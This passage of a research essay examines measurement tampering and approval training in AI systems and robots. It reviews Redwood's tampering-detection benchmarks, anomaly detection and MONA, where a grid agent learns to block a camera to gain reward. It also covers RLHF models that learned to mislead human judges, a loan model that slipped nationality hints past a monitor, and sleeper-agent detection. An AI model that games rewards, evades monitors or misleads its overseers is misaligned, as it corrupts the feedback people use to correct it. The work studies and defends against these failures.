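Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) use the term more broadly in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They apply it when something has subverted several measurements so that they all indicate a good outcome that didn't happen. One of their examples is a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first instead. It passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody has altered the tests, so under the narrower definition this is a wrong result that happens to look right.

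### Redwood's four datasets

Roger, Greenblatt and their co-authors at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether a model that predicts measurements well can be turned into a detector of tampering. They wrote or generated text examples of tampering, without training any AI to tamper.

| Dataset | What the detector must decide | Measurements | Training cases | Score for predicting single measurements |
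|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Shine, hardness and printed description of the contents | 25,000 | 0.97 |
| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story really makes its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call and the transactions | 3,825 | 0.92 |
| Text properties | Whether a passage meets a stated condition | Whether an edited version contains joy, predictions and a film reference | 5,313 | 0.84 |
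| Function correctness | Whether a program does what its description asks | Test results | 113,560 | 0.77 |

Each score is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen positive measurement above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. This split imitates an AI that first copies people, so that others can understand its actions, and then improves by reinforcement learning until nobody can follow what it does. In the untrusted part, a *real positive* is a case where every measurement is good and so is the outcome. In a *fake positive*, every measurement is good but the outcome is bad. The detector never receives the true outcomes in training. It has to give real positives higher scores than fake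 ones, and random guessing would again get 0.5.

The most successful method relies on botched attempts. Suppose an attempt at tampering fools each of three sensors with probability $q$, independently. All three are fooled with probability $q^3$, and the sensors disagree with probability

$$1 - q^3 - (1-q)^3.$$

With $q = 0.8$, the tampering attempt succeeds completely 51 per cent of the time and leaves the sensors in disagreement 48 per cent of the time. Roger and colleagues train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to distinguish cases where the sensors disagree from the trusted cases. They then apply it to cases where all the sensors indicate success. If the model represents botched and successful tampering similarly, the probe will detect both.

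They also tested several other methods:

- A "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake positives will look stranger than real ones.
- Another method removes the information about whether all the sensors were positive from the model's internal activity, then trains a probe on what is left.
- Exclusion fine-tuning withholds part of the combined sensor result during training, to encourage the model to rely on the real outcome.

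On the diamond data, four methods beat the simplest forms of training. Roger and colleagues write in their discussion that these methods almost matched a probe trained on the true outcomes, but they contradict this in their account of the diamond results, where they write that none came close. On the stories, the probe for botched attempts did best but was far from perfect, while probes trained only on the trusted set scored below 0.5, which means they tended to rate fakes above real successes. The probe for botched attempts also did best on the text properties, but again fell well short of a probe trained on the true outcomes. For function correctness, no method clearly improved on the simplest training.

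Roger and colleagues suspect that the last two datasets are harder partly because they lack clear evidence of failed tampering. An ordinary wrong program passes some tests and fails others, so mixed results aren't evidence of tampering.

The benchmark also leaves out the training pressure that would make tampering dangerous. Its examples are fixed and cannot adapt to avoid the detector, whereas a policy trained for good measurements would be under pressure to raise $q$. At $q = 0.99$, an attempt leaves disagreeing sensors only 3 per cent of the time, so the probe would have few examples to learn from when it was most needed. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could create partial tampering themselves, or train a model to tamper in a safe test environment, but they tried neither.

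### Looking for an unusual mechanism

The benchmark also drew on mechanistic anomaly detection, an idea Christiano set out in 2022. Three sensors ordinarily agree because there really is a diamond, but in a tampered case they agree because something has interfered with each of them. A detector might be able to tell the two cases apart by how the model arrives at its prediction, even though the prediction is the same. It wouldn't need examples of tampering, only a record of how the model normally works.

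Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this idea on language models with planted odd habits. They trained detectors to flag cases whose internal features differed substantially from those in the training environment, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues conclude that the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings, but that high-stakes use will probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

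An unusual mechanism can be harmless. A robot that has found a gentler way to hold a glass would also behave differently than it did before, and a detector that flagged every new technique would reject many of the improvements training is meant to produce.

### Removing the reason to block the camera

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) changes how an AI is trained, rather than trying to detect tampering, so that the AI gains nothing by preparing for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows. If an agent blocks a camera at step 3 and collects an undeserved reward at step 20, training makes the blocking more likely.

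Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with what it earns at that step:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i, a_i) = r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn long tasks, but only by taking steps the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove, within a formal model of incentives, that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making that action look better than it is.

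They test the method in a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox, where an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can get both boxes into the hole. Suppose the intended solution takes $n$ steps and the solution with the blocked camera takes $m$. Blocking the camera pays if

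$$2 - 0.01m > 1 - 0.01n, \quad \text{or} \quad m - n < 100.$$

On a small grid the detour is much shorter than 100 steps, so blocking the camera is the better strategy under the stated reward.

The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. For MONA, Farquhar and colleagues derived the approval from a policy that already did the task as intended. Blocking the camera earns no approval because it doesn't bring that policy closer to its goal. It also immediately subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and the reward for the second box comes too late to count. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task. Looking further ahead also made blocking more likely, but even with a lot of noise they found a setting at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera.

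Those results come from an exact calculation over every state of the grid. Farquhar and colleagues also trained neural networks on the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from their released data. Under ordinary training, the network exploited the blocked camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. Under MONA, it exploited the camera in 0.0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

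Perfect approval is rarely available, so Heath replaced it with approval from learned models, which estimated how likely each action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely to be part of cheating. The best version never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole is unlikely to discover a trick that uses two boxes, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

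The overseer has to base approval on what they expect an action to lead to, not on what actually happened. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with a language model that rewrites loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. They built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor didn't notice. MONA prevented this, but the hints returned when the researchers based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model went on to make.

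The method can't prevent a bad action that is rewarded within a single step. It also gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, where they preferred better monitoring.

### From the vault to a robot arm

None of these experiments involved a physical robot. Whether their lessons apply to one depends partly on what the robot can reach. A wrist camera moves with the arm, so every arm movement changes what the camera records. A robot could bump a camera on the workbench or put a box in front of it, but couldn't touch one on the far wall. A vision-language-action model outputs only movement commands, so it has no direct way to edit a recording. A general-purpose model that plans the robot's work may also have access to files and logs, which would make it more like the vault's AI.

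Blocking a camera also has to benefit the robot. It does in Camera Dropbox, because the episode continues unless the camera detects a box going in. By contrast, if a supervisor approves a glass only after seeing it on the shelf, a robot that hid the shelf would normally lose approval. The risk is greater with a monitor that checks for collisions and assumes that none occurred if it detects none. If a robot often worked with its arm in front of such a monitor, fewer collisions would be recorded, and training could reinforce the habit even if it began by accident.

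The most successful method in Redwood's benchmark needs several measurements that rarely disagree without tampering. A robot may have three cameras and a set of joint sensors, but these often disagree for other reasons, such as the camera angle that made the FailBench grapes seem to be in the gripper. A probe trained on such disagreements might learn to detect awkward camera angles instead of tampering. A robot's cameras are therefore more like the function tests, where the method failed, than like the diamond's three measurements.

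Human demonstrations are the natural trusted set for a robot. An operator who moves the arm by remote control has no reason to interfere with the cameras, and other people can understand what the operator is doing. But the measurements in a trusted set have to be accurate, so somebody would first have to inspect the glasses for hidden cracks.

MONA would require engineers to change how they reward robots. A robot's step could be the short run of movement commands that its policy issues at one time, and the overseer would have to judge each run without seeing how it turned out. Success labels instead depend on the outcome. A value function that learns from them, like the one in Amin and colleagues' robot, could credit any early movement that tends to lead to approval, including one that spoils the camera's view. Replacing the value function with an overseer's foresight would remove that credit,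 but it wouldn't discourage a hard grip whose force the overseer can't see.

The vault's problem looks solvable because its predictor has to account for the tampering, without which the camera would have shown an empty pedestal. An unobserved crack doesn't change the clip, so a model can predict the clip perfectly without representing the crack. The model might still represent the crack if it also has to predict torque readings or what happens when somebody pours in hot tea. Otherwise, even a perfect direct translator may have nothing about the crack to report.

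## Does approval training teach robots to conceal harm?

A robot with no information about a crack can't hide the crack on purpose, but it can still learn a habit that cracks more glasses. The argument that approval training will teach robots such habits has four premises:

1. Some harms do not reach the supervisor.
2. Avoiding them takes time or effort that the supervisor does see.
3. Training tries out behaviour that saves this time or effort.
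4. No other signal penalises the harm.

If all four premises are true, the robot will probably do more hidden harm after training than before. None of them gives the robot a motive to hide anything, so the argument can succeed without showing that robots learn to deceive.

### The premises and their weak points

Clips often don't show force or near-misses, so the first premise is hard to dispute. The best objection is that many hidden harms are discovered later, as when the cracked glass breaks and its owner complains. But a complaint can correct the training only if somebody traces it to the right execution. If the robot has put that glass away 50 times, the engineer has 50 similar clips to choose from. A near-miss that the person never noticed won't lead to a complaint.

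The second premise is more doubtful, because careful movement is often also the most reliable. Let $C$ be the penalty for failure in Amin and colleagues' reward, measured in time steps. Suppose slow handling takes $\Delta T$ more steps on average than fast handling, and its success rate is higher by $\Delta p$. Slow handling then earns the higher reward if

$$C\,\Delta p > \Delta T.$$

If $C$ is 1,000 and slow handling takes 50 extra steps, slow handling earns more reward only if it succeeds more than 5 percentage points more often. That is plausible early in training, when fast handling may fail one time in five. Once fast handling succeeds 97 per cent of the time, slow handling can be at most 3 points more reliable, so fast handling earns more reward. The protection therefore weakens as the robot improves. It may not cover grip force at all, because a hard grip can crack more glasses and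 still drop fewer.

One objection to the third premise is that most robots start by imitating people, and a policy that stays close to human demonstrations explores little. Dharna and colleagues recount two cases from computer games that suggest imitation helps but isn't a guarantee. OpenAI trained a Minecraft agent on videos of people playing and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted, and the reward counted the item anyway. A version with extra training on the first few minutes of human games, in which people make basic tools properly, didn't exploit the glitch.

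In the other case, an agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeons of the game NetHack. It succeeded 40 per cent of the time by eating a mould that made it hallucinate, then waiting until a nearby monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier methods hadn't found this trick, and the researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored more effectively.

How much exploration a robot needs depends on the harm. Grip force already varies between attempts, so training can favour harder grips without the robot having to discover a new behaviour. But suppose that hiding a crack takes five movements, each of which the starting policy makes independently one time in 20, and none of which earns approval by itself. The full sequence would occur about once in 3.2 million executions, and Amin and colleagues collected 600 in each round of their laundry test. The premise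 is therefore much more plausible for a gradual drift towards harder grips than for a manoeuvre that looks deliberate.

The fourth premise, as stated, is false for many robots, since controllers and safety standards can limit force whatever the supervisor approves. But a harmful grip can fall within the limit. If the controller stops the gripper at 100 N and a particular glass cracks at 60 N, training can still raise the usual grip from 40 to 90 N. A penalty for straying from the starting policy also slows this drift, but it applies equally to harmless improvements.

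### A supervisor who knows the policy

Even if all four premises hold, a sufficiently well-informed supervisor could allow for the harms they can't see. Lang and colleagues prove in an appendix that if the supervisor knows the policy and the environment exactly, and reasons perfectly, then the average apparent return equals the average true return:

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi).$$

The supervisor knows how often each course of events produces each clip, so their beliefs, averaged over all the clips, match how often each course of events really happens. They could even give correct feedback without watching any clips, by working out what the policy achieves on average.

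In the earlier example, fast handling cracks 40 per cent of the glasses. A supervisor who knows this scores every fast clip at 4 points, which is 9 too high for a cracked glass and 6 too low for an intact one. The errors cancel, because $0.4 \times 9 = 0.6 \times 6$. Slow handling scores 7, so the supervisor correctly prefers it.

Approval training can reward concealment even when the supervisor reasons perfectly, if the supervisor doesn't know the particular policy. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, the supervisor has only a general expectation of how policies behave. Some episodes start badly through no fault of the policy, and a worthwhile detour would reveal the bad start. For some parameter values, approval training selects a policy that skips the detour and so hides the bad start.

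The perfectly informed supervisor may also judge a whole policy correctly but fail to improve it through training. Suppose a policy grips gently half the time and hard the other half, and the clips look identical. The supervisor gives every clip the same score, so the scores don't push the policy towards the gentle grip. The supervisor could choose correctly between two finished robots, one gentle and one rough, but only because they already know how often each breaks a glass.

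Lang and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic, and studies of human raters support that judgement. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's preferences between pieces of text and found that 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that raters' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Neither study used robot clips, but people who don't notice a change to their own answers are unlikely to keep an accurate running estimate of a robot's crack rate.

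### What counts as deception

Researchers disagree about whether deception requires an intention. Park and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. It applies the word to OpenAI's simulated hand and notes that the system had no explicit awareness of the human evaluator. Lang and colleagues base their definition of deceptive inflation on the survey's definition.

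*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) sets out a stricter definition developed by Ward and colleagues. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it.

In the case of a robot whose grip has gradually tightened during training, the supervisor falsely believes that the glass is intact. If the robot has no beliefs about cracks, it doesn't believe this, so it trivially meets the last condition. Whether it meets all the conditions then depends on whether it intentionally causes the supervisor's approval.

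| Behaviour | Deception by effect? | Deception by intention? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty gripper cracks one glass | No | No |
| The grip has drifted harder because supervisors kept approving the clips | Yes | No, if only the finished policy counts |
| The robot senses cracks and regularly turns them away from the camera | Yes | Yes, if it does this to win approval |

The finished policy in the middle row squeezes just as hard when nobody is judging it, which is good evidence that it isn't trying to influence a judgement. The training process does respond to approval, though, and further training would loosen the grip if supervisors began to reject hard ones. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. One could therefore count the policy and its training together as one agent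 that intends to win approval. This seems to stretch intention too far, because the engineers run the training and decide what it rewards.

The difference affects how an engineer can detect the harm. If a robot deliberately turns a crack away from the camera, it must have some internal record of the crack, which an engineer might be able to find. If the grip has merely drifted, there may be no such record, and the engineer has to measure the force or inspect the glass. The difference also affects blame, because responsibility for a drifted grip lies mostly with the people who chose what to reward and what to show the supervisor. Calling the robot deceptive can obscure this.

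The glass is cracked in both cases, but the cause may affect what happens next. If a second camera showed the cracks, a robot whose grip had drifted would keep squeezing in full view until somebody retrained it, while a robot that hides cracks on purpose might look for a place that neither camera covers.

### Evidence from robots

OpenAI's simulated hand is still the clearest case of a robot learning to mislead its judges through training on human approval. However, it is only an anecdote, and the hand faked a grasp rather than hiding damage.

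Simulated robots trained by model judges have been easier to study. In a nut-assembly task, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* compared the reward a vision-language model gave during training with the true reward. Training exploited the model's false approvals, so the model's reward rose but the robot never learned to complete the task. This result supports the premise that training exploits a judge's mistakes. It is weaker evidence about hidden harm, because an engineer could have discovered the failure by checking whether the nut was in place.

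No published study appears to show a physical robot learning from human approval to conceal harm. The closest result comes from the real arm in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment, but its reward came from a learned visual model, and opening the wrong drawer was a visible mistake. Physical robots can mislead people by design. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes one that playfully tricks people as it hands over a cone-shaped object, imitating Turkish ice cream vendors. Its designers chose the trick, so it isn't evidence about what approval would teach.

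Optimisation on real hardware can also exploit a flawed score when no human is judging. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score but didn't oscillate stably. It had become a radio receiver, and the signals it picked up from nearby computers were steady enough to pass a two-millisecond test. The experiment is limited evidence about robots, because a circuit is very different from a robot arm.

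The lack of an example on a physical robot is only weak evidence that the problem doesn't occur, because few robot studies measure harms that the supervisor can't see. When Amin and colleagues trained real robots, for example, the success rate wouldn't have shown whether the robots' grip was tightening.

Engineers could run a direct test by training some copies of a policy on labels from people who see only clips and other copies on labels from people who also inspect the glasses, then comparing the damage. If the two methods led to cracks in 10 and 5 per cent of executions, about 430 test executions of each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The engineers would also need several training runs with each kind of label, because the result of a single run might be due to chance.

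### Evidence from language models

The most direct evidence about real human judges comes from text and code. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for approval training of language models. One model chose between two answers to questions about long stories and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. The first model's rewards came from models of human judgement. The second earned credit for any program that passed the two easiest tests, a simple substitute for how people check code.

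Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers judge output from before and after training, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings, but approval rose. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Setting | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
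|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The judges put in at least as much effort with the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's code. That code was harder to read and often passed all their tests even when it was wrong. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

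Among the robot examples, the mistakes in this study are closer to the broken rim than to the hairline crack. The readers had the story and the programmers could run the code, so with enough time they could have found many of the mistakes. The study therefore supports the claim that training can make visible errors harder to notice, but it doesn't cover errors that leave no evidence.

The results are also in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the reward models had scored the answers without access to the story. The model in training received stories cut so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and had little to improve except its persuasiveness.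 The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and prompted it to reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they went back to the incomplete stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance (50 per cent), and they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. However, accuracy had little room to fall. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human study, so their results don't explain the increases in the table for programming, where the shortened text affected roughly a third of the problems. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

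The flaw they found makes the original study less informative about ordinary language-model training, but the flaw is relevant to robots. A reward model that scores an argument without the story is much like one that scores a grip without force readings. The improvement with full stories suggests that a model may learn to do the task properly when both it and its judge have the necessary information.

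*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports results consistent with the original study's. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the top rating, but all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common. One of them is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A robot's success report can do this by leaving out a harm.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs from the model's internal activity. Their method had worked almost perfectly on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the model trained by RLHF, it did little better than guessing, perhaps because that model didn't represent its mistakes as mistakes, whereas the sleeper agent's flaws followed a planted rule. Similarly, a detector that works well on a robot deliberately trained to hide cracks might miss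 a grip that drifted into hiding them without such training.

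## Giving the supervisor more to observe

When a robot's grip has drifted harder, adding a force sensor seems the obvious answer, but it matters who receives the readings.

In *When Does Touch Matter?*, Jiang, Dominguez and Seita (2026) trained a robot hand to pick a particular object out of clutter. A policy that received touch and force readings as well as camera images succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, compared with 14 of 25 for a policy that received only images. It also detected poor contacts earlier and corrected its grasp before lifting, which may well be gentler on the objects. But a supervisor who judged these trials from video would have learned nothing new about force. Even with the images-only policy, the hand's low-level controller used force estimates to give way on contact. A robot can therefore use force readings to plan and carry out its movements while its supervisor receives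 none.

Approval can depend on force only if the person who labels the execution sees the force readings or the formula that computes the reward uses them. Feeding the readings to a reward model isn't enough if its labels come from people who saw only the clip.

### Touch and force records

In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) use touch readings to help calculate the reward. Each of the robot's two fingers has a sensor that records how its surface deforms. A network takes 16 of these readings from the execution so far and estimates how much of the task the robot has completed, and they add that estimate to the reward. On a real cube-lifting task, this raised the success rate from 37 to 97 per cent.

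The same reward could still miss an excessive squeeze. Before the network receives the readings, software divides every value $x_i$ by the largest in the sequence:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}.$$

Wu and colleagues deliberately remove the absolute force from the sensor readings so that the reward carries over to other objects. If the robot squeezes harder and every reading doubles, the network receives the same numbers, so the reward doesn't depend on how hard the robot squeezed even though the sensor measured it. Engineers could fix this by passing the peak force separately to the reward or the supervisor.

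Touch can also be ambiguous. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoTacWAM* that a plug may meet strong resistance either because it has seated properly or because it is jammed against the front of the socket. Their failure detector therefore uses the recent history of forces and joint movements. In recorded insertions, it caught 95 per cent of the failures labelled by rule-based software. Using the detector to decide when to retry raised the robot's success rate from 50 to 80 per cent over 20 trials. A supervisor would also need to see both force and movement, since a force of 30 N suggests a jam if the plug is 2 mm short of fully in, but not if it is all the way in.

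Their measurements also suggest how much touch adds to a close-up camera. A network using only wrist-camera images correctly judged whether the fingers were touching the object in 93 per cent of cases, while always giving the same answer would have been right in 81 per cent. It identified which of four broad levels the force fell into 79 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for a network using touch. This comparison is biased towards touch because the correct answers came from the touch sensors.

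Software can also predict touch readings from images, as in *FELT* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026). These predictions help robots with tasks such as inserting pegs and wiping marks off a surface, but they would be poor evidence for a supervisor because similar images can go with different touch readings. If the clips of a cracked glass and an intact one are identical, the predicted readings will be identical too. A supervisor might even mistake the prediction for a measurement and trust the clip more.

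Real force data may also add little. When Bedi added force data to the joint data used to detect false successes, detection did not measurably improve. The simulated joint data had no noise, so it may already have contained most of the information in the force readings.

People seem to use force information when they can feel it. In *PACE* (2026), people demonstrated a two-pin insertion by remote control. Their peak force averaged 10.0 N when the hand controller let them feel the contact and 16.7 N when it didn't. In *Prometheus* (2025), users who moved an egg by remote control applied about 36 per cent less force with feedback. Since policies imitate demonstrations, this feedback could make robots gentler before anybody judges them. It is less certain that a supervisor who sees the force on a graph would respond like someone who feels it.

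### Other viewpoints

A camera that the supervisor can move has an advantage over a second fixed one, because the supervisor can look wherever something seems doubtful. But if the supervisor moves it only after the robot has finished, it can show a glass balanced on the edge of the shelf but not a near-miss a minute earlier. A simulator avoids this limit because it can redraw any past moment from any angle, much as Luo and colleagues redrew scenes to repair their reward.

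A fixed camera always has the same blind spots, and a policy can learn to exploit them during training. Engineers could move the camera between executions. Suppose a hand hovering in front of an object looks like a grasp only to a camera within 15 degrees of a certain direction. If the engineers choose the camera's horizontal direction at random each time, the pose will fool the supervisor in only one execution in twelve on average. This works only if the policy can't tell where the camera is, and a robot with a camera on its head might be able to see the supervisor's camera. Many kitchens also have few places to put a camera.

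### Inspecting the glass afterwards

Inspection can reveal a crack that no camera shows. In the earlier glass example, the trusting supervisor values fast handling at 8.5 points and slow handling at 7, although fast handling is really worth only 4. Now suppose that somebody inspects a randomly chosen share $a$ of the glasses. The supervisor gives each execution a numerical score, and a reward model that receives only the clip learns the average. Inspected fast executions average 4 points and the others 8.5, so fast handling as a whole scores

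$$(1-a) \times 8.5 + a \times 4 = 8.5 - 4.5a.$$

This score falls below 7 only when $a$ is greater than one third. Inspecting one glass in ten lowers it to 8.05, so training still selects the fast grip.

The engineers could compensate by subtracting an extra penalty $K$ for every crack the inspector finds. Fast handling cracks 40 per cent of the glasses, so slow handling wins if

$$8.5 - 4.5a - 0.4aK < 7.$$

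If 10 per cent of the glasses are inspected, $K$ must exceed 26 points. At 20 per cent, 7.5 points are enough to bring the two grips level, but at 1 per cent the engineers would need about 364. Large, rare penalties also make training erratic. If each training round had 126 executions, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments, and 1 per cent of the glasses were inspected, about 60 per cent of rounds would contain no discovered crack.

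The penalty doesn't work if the supervisor compares pairs of clips instead of scoring them, because a cracked glass loses only one comparison however large the penalty is. Even if somebody inspected every glass, the supervisor would prefer fast handling to slow handling in about 57 per cent of comparisons, since 60 per cent of the glasses handled fast arrive intact and those win 95 per cent of the time. Engineers would have to collect numerical scores or give the reward model the inspection results.

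Inspecting some glasses is much more efficient if it changes what the supervisor believes about the rest. If somebody checks 30 glasses after fast handling, there is a 98 per cent chance that more than six will be cracked. A supervisor who estimates the crack rate from that sample will then suspect a crack in more than 20 per cent of fast clips, which is enough to make slow handling look better even when nobody has inspected the glass. The engineers would have to repeat the check as training changed the grip.

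These calculations assume that the inspector finds every crack. Suppose the inspector finds only half of them and takes the other damaged glasses to be intact. Inspected fast executions then average

$$0.2 \times (-5) + 0.8 \times 10 = 7,$$

so even if somebody inspected every glass, fast handling would only tie with slow.

The robot must also be unable to predict which glasses somebody will inspect. If a person always stands nearby before an inspection, training could produce a robot that handles glasses slowly when someone is there and quickly when no one is. That robot would score $8.5 - 1.5a$, which is more than a robot that always handles glasses slowly would score, unless somebody inspects every glass.

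### Waiting for the consequences

A supervisor could also wait to see whether the glass breaks. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether later feedback helps, using chatbots that give shopping advice. The chatbot knows the facts about three products, but the customer doesn't. If customers rate the advice before they have used what they bought, the chatbot can earn a high rating by raising false hopes. One trained chatbot claimed that two products had the 8K resolution a customer wanted when neither did.

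Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation is an alternative to immediate ratings. A model simulates what the customer does and what happens next, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. During training, language models played the customers and gave the ratings. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, meaning that customers often bought products that didn't meet their needs. With hindsight, both satisfaction and real value rose. The chatbots trained with hindsight also did better in a separate study with human participants.

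The simulated outcome doesn't have to be accurate in every case, as long as the chatbot's advice can't influence how the simulator models the product. The chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating. A similar approach could work for the glass, even if nobody knows which glasses are cracked. If the simulator shows the glass breaking under hot tea after 40 per cent of fast placements, the supervisor's scores will average 4, which is correct. If it shows breakage after only 10 per cent, the scores will average 8.5 and training will again select the fast grip. Somebody therefore has to estimate the real crack rate first, using real glasses.

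Waiting for real outcomes avoids this, but some cracked glasses don't break in time. Suppose the supervisor waits a month and gives the full 10 points to every glass that is still whole. If a share $h$ of the cracked glasses have broken by then, fast handling scores $10 - 6h$, so slow handling scores higher only if more than half of them have broken. A robot that puts away 20 glasses a day would handle about 600 before the first scores arrived. Somebody would also still have to trace each broken glass to the execution that cracked it.

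### Exact state in a simulator

A simulator can provide the outcome at once, and Fan and colleagues used one to show that safety labels can change a policy's behaviour. They ran the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ on ten tabletop tasks, eight times from each of 200 starting arrangements. Of the 1,600 runs, 1,577 succeeded, but 202 of those broke a safety limit. The team then made 607 pairs, each with a safe and an unsafe success from the same starting arrangement, which a success label couldn't have distinguished.

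They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that needs no separate reward model. Write $L(e)$ for the policy's average error in reproducing the actions of execution $e$, and $L_0(e)$ for the error before training. For a safe execution $e^+$ and an unsafe one $e^-$, training minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\beta\left[(L(e^+) - L_0(e^+)) - (L(e^-) - L_0(e^-))\right]}\right) + \lambda L(e^+).$$

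The first term shrinks as the policy gets better at reproducing the safe execution relative to the unsafe one. The second term stops the policy from drifting away from both. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how strong these two effects are.

Fan and colleagues tested each policy on the same 200 episodes, which used starting arrangements that were not in the training data.

| Training | Success | Episodes within all safety limits | Unsafe successes |
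|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original policy | 99.5% | 85.0% | 14.5% |
| Imitating a random selection of successes | 99.0% | 84.0% | 15.5% |
| Imitating a random selection of safe successes | 99.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Preference pairs, average of three runs | 98.7% | 90.8% | 8.2% |

Imitating only the safe successes made little difference, perhaps because seven in eight successes were safe already. The preference pairs worked better, but the three runs varied, with safety rates of 94.5, 89.5 and 88.5 per cent. The weakest run had only seven more safe episodes than the original policy, a difference that could be due to chance.

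The study provides only limited evidence about hidden harms. Nearly all the unsafe successes involved pushing another object more than 5 mm, which a camera can often show, so whether the same training would reduce excessive force remains untested. The study covered one policy and tested it on the same ten tasks used in training. The method also needs examples of both safe and unsafe successes. From three starting arrangements of one task, all the policy's successes were unsafe, so there was no safer execution to prefer.

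To repeat the experiment on a real robot, engineers would have to replace the simulator's measurements. Fan and colleagues list nine signals that their limits depend on. Three are available from a robot's standard equipment. Five require calibration, and some of those also need sensors that not every arm has. The ninth, the movement of other objects, requires external tracking, and it is the harm that their training mainly reduced. The robot's force sensors also can't measure a collision between two objects it isn't holding, such as when it knocks a jar into a glass. Simulators also miss harms that nobody has programmed, such as a glass cracking.

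### What the extra information costs

A hand like the one Jiang and colleagues used has 508 touch points, each measuring force in three directions. At ten readings a second, a 20-second execution produces about 300,000 numbers. Nobody can read that many, so engineers have to summarise them, and the summary may omit the harm. For example, the peak force doesn't show how long the squeeze lasted.

Even a single number is useful only if the supervisor knows how to interpret it. A peak force of 43 N may be safe for a saucepan and too much for a wine glass. Fan and colleagues had this problem when they tried to add another contact limit to their benchmark. They could easily calculate the new measure from existing recordings, but they couldn't justify a threshold, so they left the measure out of the safety score.

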